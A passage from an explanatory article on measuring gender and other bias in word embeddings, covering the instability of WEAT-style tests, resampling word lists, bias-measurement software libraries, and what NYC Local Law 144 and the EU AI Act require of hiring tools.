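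Dutch pronouns give even worse results. A set of five pairs that includes them gives 0.217, and *hij* and *zij* ("he" and "she") alone give 0.365. *Zij* also means "they", and the words at the supposedly feminine end of that direction include the Dutch for "we" and "their". Guilbeault and Desikan had left the pronouns out of their main Dutch analysis for this reason, and they chose the five main pairs before they looked at any results. If they had chosen the pairs afterwards, readers could suspect them of dropping those that gave the wrong answer. Their explanation for the reversed result of *man* and *vrouw* ("man" and "woman"), that *man* is also an informal form of address, is less secure because they offered it after seeing the result.

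They also checked each gender direction on word pairs they had not used to define it. The male word scored as more masculine in all 27 Dutch pairs, all 20 Estonian, all 18 Mandarin and 10 of 11 Persian. Any audit can include this check, since it takes a few minutes and does not involve the bias under study.

The replications don't support a ranking of languages. Each used only one set of vectors, so the gap between Dutch and Mandarin could come from the models. The raters matter too, since the Mandarin correlation was −0.111 with ratings from Hong Kong and −0.189 with ratings from mainland China and a smaller set of words.

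### An invented comparison of two embeddings

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether embedding B is less biased than embedding A on the career and family test, with eight men's and eight women's names. All the numbers in this example are invented. Training each embedding with five seeds gives these effect sizes:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
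| A | 1.24 | 1.31 | 1.18 | 1.27 | 1.20 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

Every score for A is higher than every score for B. The averages differ by 0.46, and the standard error from the seeds is only 0.04. A's average is above the significance threshold of 0.85 and B's is below it, so a careless auditor would report that A is biased and B is not.

The next table gives each name's association with career rather than family, using seed 1.

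| Men's names | A | B | Women's names | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.12 | 0.09 | Amy | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Paul | 0.10 | 0.11 | Joan | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Kevin | 0.09 | 0.05 | Sarah | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Steve | 0.08 | 0.10 | Lisa | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Greg | 0.07 | 0.00 | Kate | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Mike | 0.05 | 0.06 | Diana | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Jeff | 0.03 | 0.03 | Donna | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Bill | 0.02 | 0.04 | Ann | −0.04 | −0.01 |

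To find out how much the result depends on the names, the auditor draws eight men's names at random with replacement from the eight on the list, so some names may repeat and others may be left out. The auditor does the same for the women's names, then recomputes each embedding's effect size and notes the difference. Both embeddings must use the same drawn names, so that quirks of a name that affect both partly cancel out.

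Over thousands of draws, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.39, ten times the standard error from the seeds. The 95% interval, from about −0.3 to 1.2, includes zero, so the test doesn't show that B is less biased.

Most of the discrepancy between A and B comes from two names, *Greg* and *Sarah*. Without them, the effect sizes are 1.21 for A and 1.26 for B, so B now has the higher score.

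The difference appeared with every seed, so it is real for these 16 names. But the claim that B is less biased is about men and women in general, and the names are only a sample of the words that could represent them. The auditor therefore needs more names rather than more seeds. If the new names varied as much as the old ones, a difference of 0.46 would need about 23 names per set to be significant. The career and family words are also a sample, and resampling them too would usually widen the interval.

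### Software that runs several measures

Comparisons are easier when one program runs every measure on every model. Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and Pérez (2020) introduced *WEFE*, a Python library that does this. A user supplies target and attribute lists, and the library rearranges them to fit each measure. For instance, WEAT needs two attribute lists, while a measure based on Garg and colleagues' distances needs only one. The library then averages the absolute scores over all the tests and ranks the embeddings from least to most biased. The ranks can be compared across measures even though the scores have different units.

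Badilla and colleagues ranked seven sets of word vectors with four measures, using 7 tests on gender, 9 on ethnicity and 9 on religion. The measures were the WEAT test statistic, its effect size, the distance measure, and one that trains a classifier on positive and negative words and checks which groups it rates as negative. Their published ranks give these correlations between pairs of measures:

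| Subject | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Ethnicity | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| Religion | −0.25 | 0.57 |

The measures agree best on gender, as Badilla and colleagues conclude. But with only seven embeddings, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant, so even some of the gender results could be due to chance. The high correlation for ethnicity is between the two versions of WEAT.

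Vectors from an algorithm called LexVec ranked as the second least biased on ethnicity by both versions of WEAT, but as the most biased by the other two measures. Vector length may explain part of this difference, because doubling the length of every vector doubles the distance measure but leaves WEAT unchanged.

Ranks also don't show how close the scores are. For gender, the two embeddings ranked last by effect size scored 0.82 and 0.84. In the invented example, a ranking would have put B ahead of A without showing that two names decided the order. Badilla and colleagues warn that the choice of words could change the rankings.

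WEFE is still in use, but it was made for word vectors. In *WEFE* (2025), an updated account of the library, Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues add five methods for reducing bias and leave contextual models to future work. Auditors of current text embedding models need other software. *FairLangProc* (2025) can run WEAT on words, sentences or words in context, but its users have to specify how to extract the vectors, and that choice alone can change the result.

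*FairLMs* (Zhang, Larionov and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger library with 33 measures. The library checks whether a measure suits the chosen model before running the measure, and it saves the settings, the library version and a fingerprint of the test data with every score. It can also check a test dataset for problems without running the model, so an auditor can reject a faulty test before seeing whom the scores favor.

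### What to put in the report

Whatever software they use, auditors should publish enough for someone else to repeat the test and judge the uncertainty:

- The exact model and version, with the date of access if a company hosts it. Guilbeault and Desikan state that they obtained OpenAI's embeddings in July 2026.
- The full word lists, including words missing from the vocabulary, and the order tested, which the UK financial regulator's note left unclear.
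- The scoring rule, the version of the standard deviation and whether the significance test is one-sided.
- Results for every model, seed and base pair, including those that are not significant or have the wrong sign.
- An interval that takes account of the choice of words, and the smallest effect the test could have detected.

### What hiring rules measure

New York City's Local Law 144 covers the results of hiring software and doesn't require a score from embeddings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) explains that employers may use an automated hiring tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates or employees.

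The basic quantity is the selection rate, the share of a group's candidates that the tool selects. DCWP's *Statement of Basis and Purpose of Proposed Rule* calls for a separate rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic category. If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the women's rate is three-quarters of the men's. Replacing the tool's embedding with one that has a lower WEAT score could raise that ratio, lower it or leave it unchanged.

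The EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk. Its duties for such systems begin on December 2, 2027, under an amendment that took effect in July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). High-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2, 2028.
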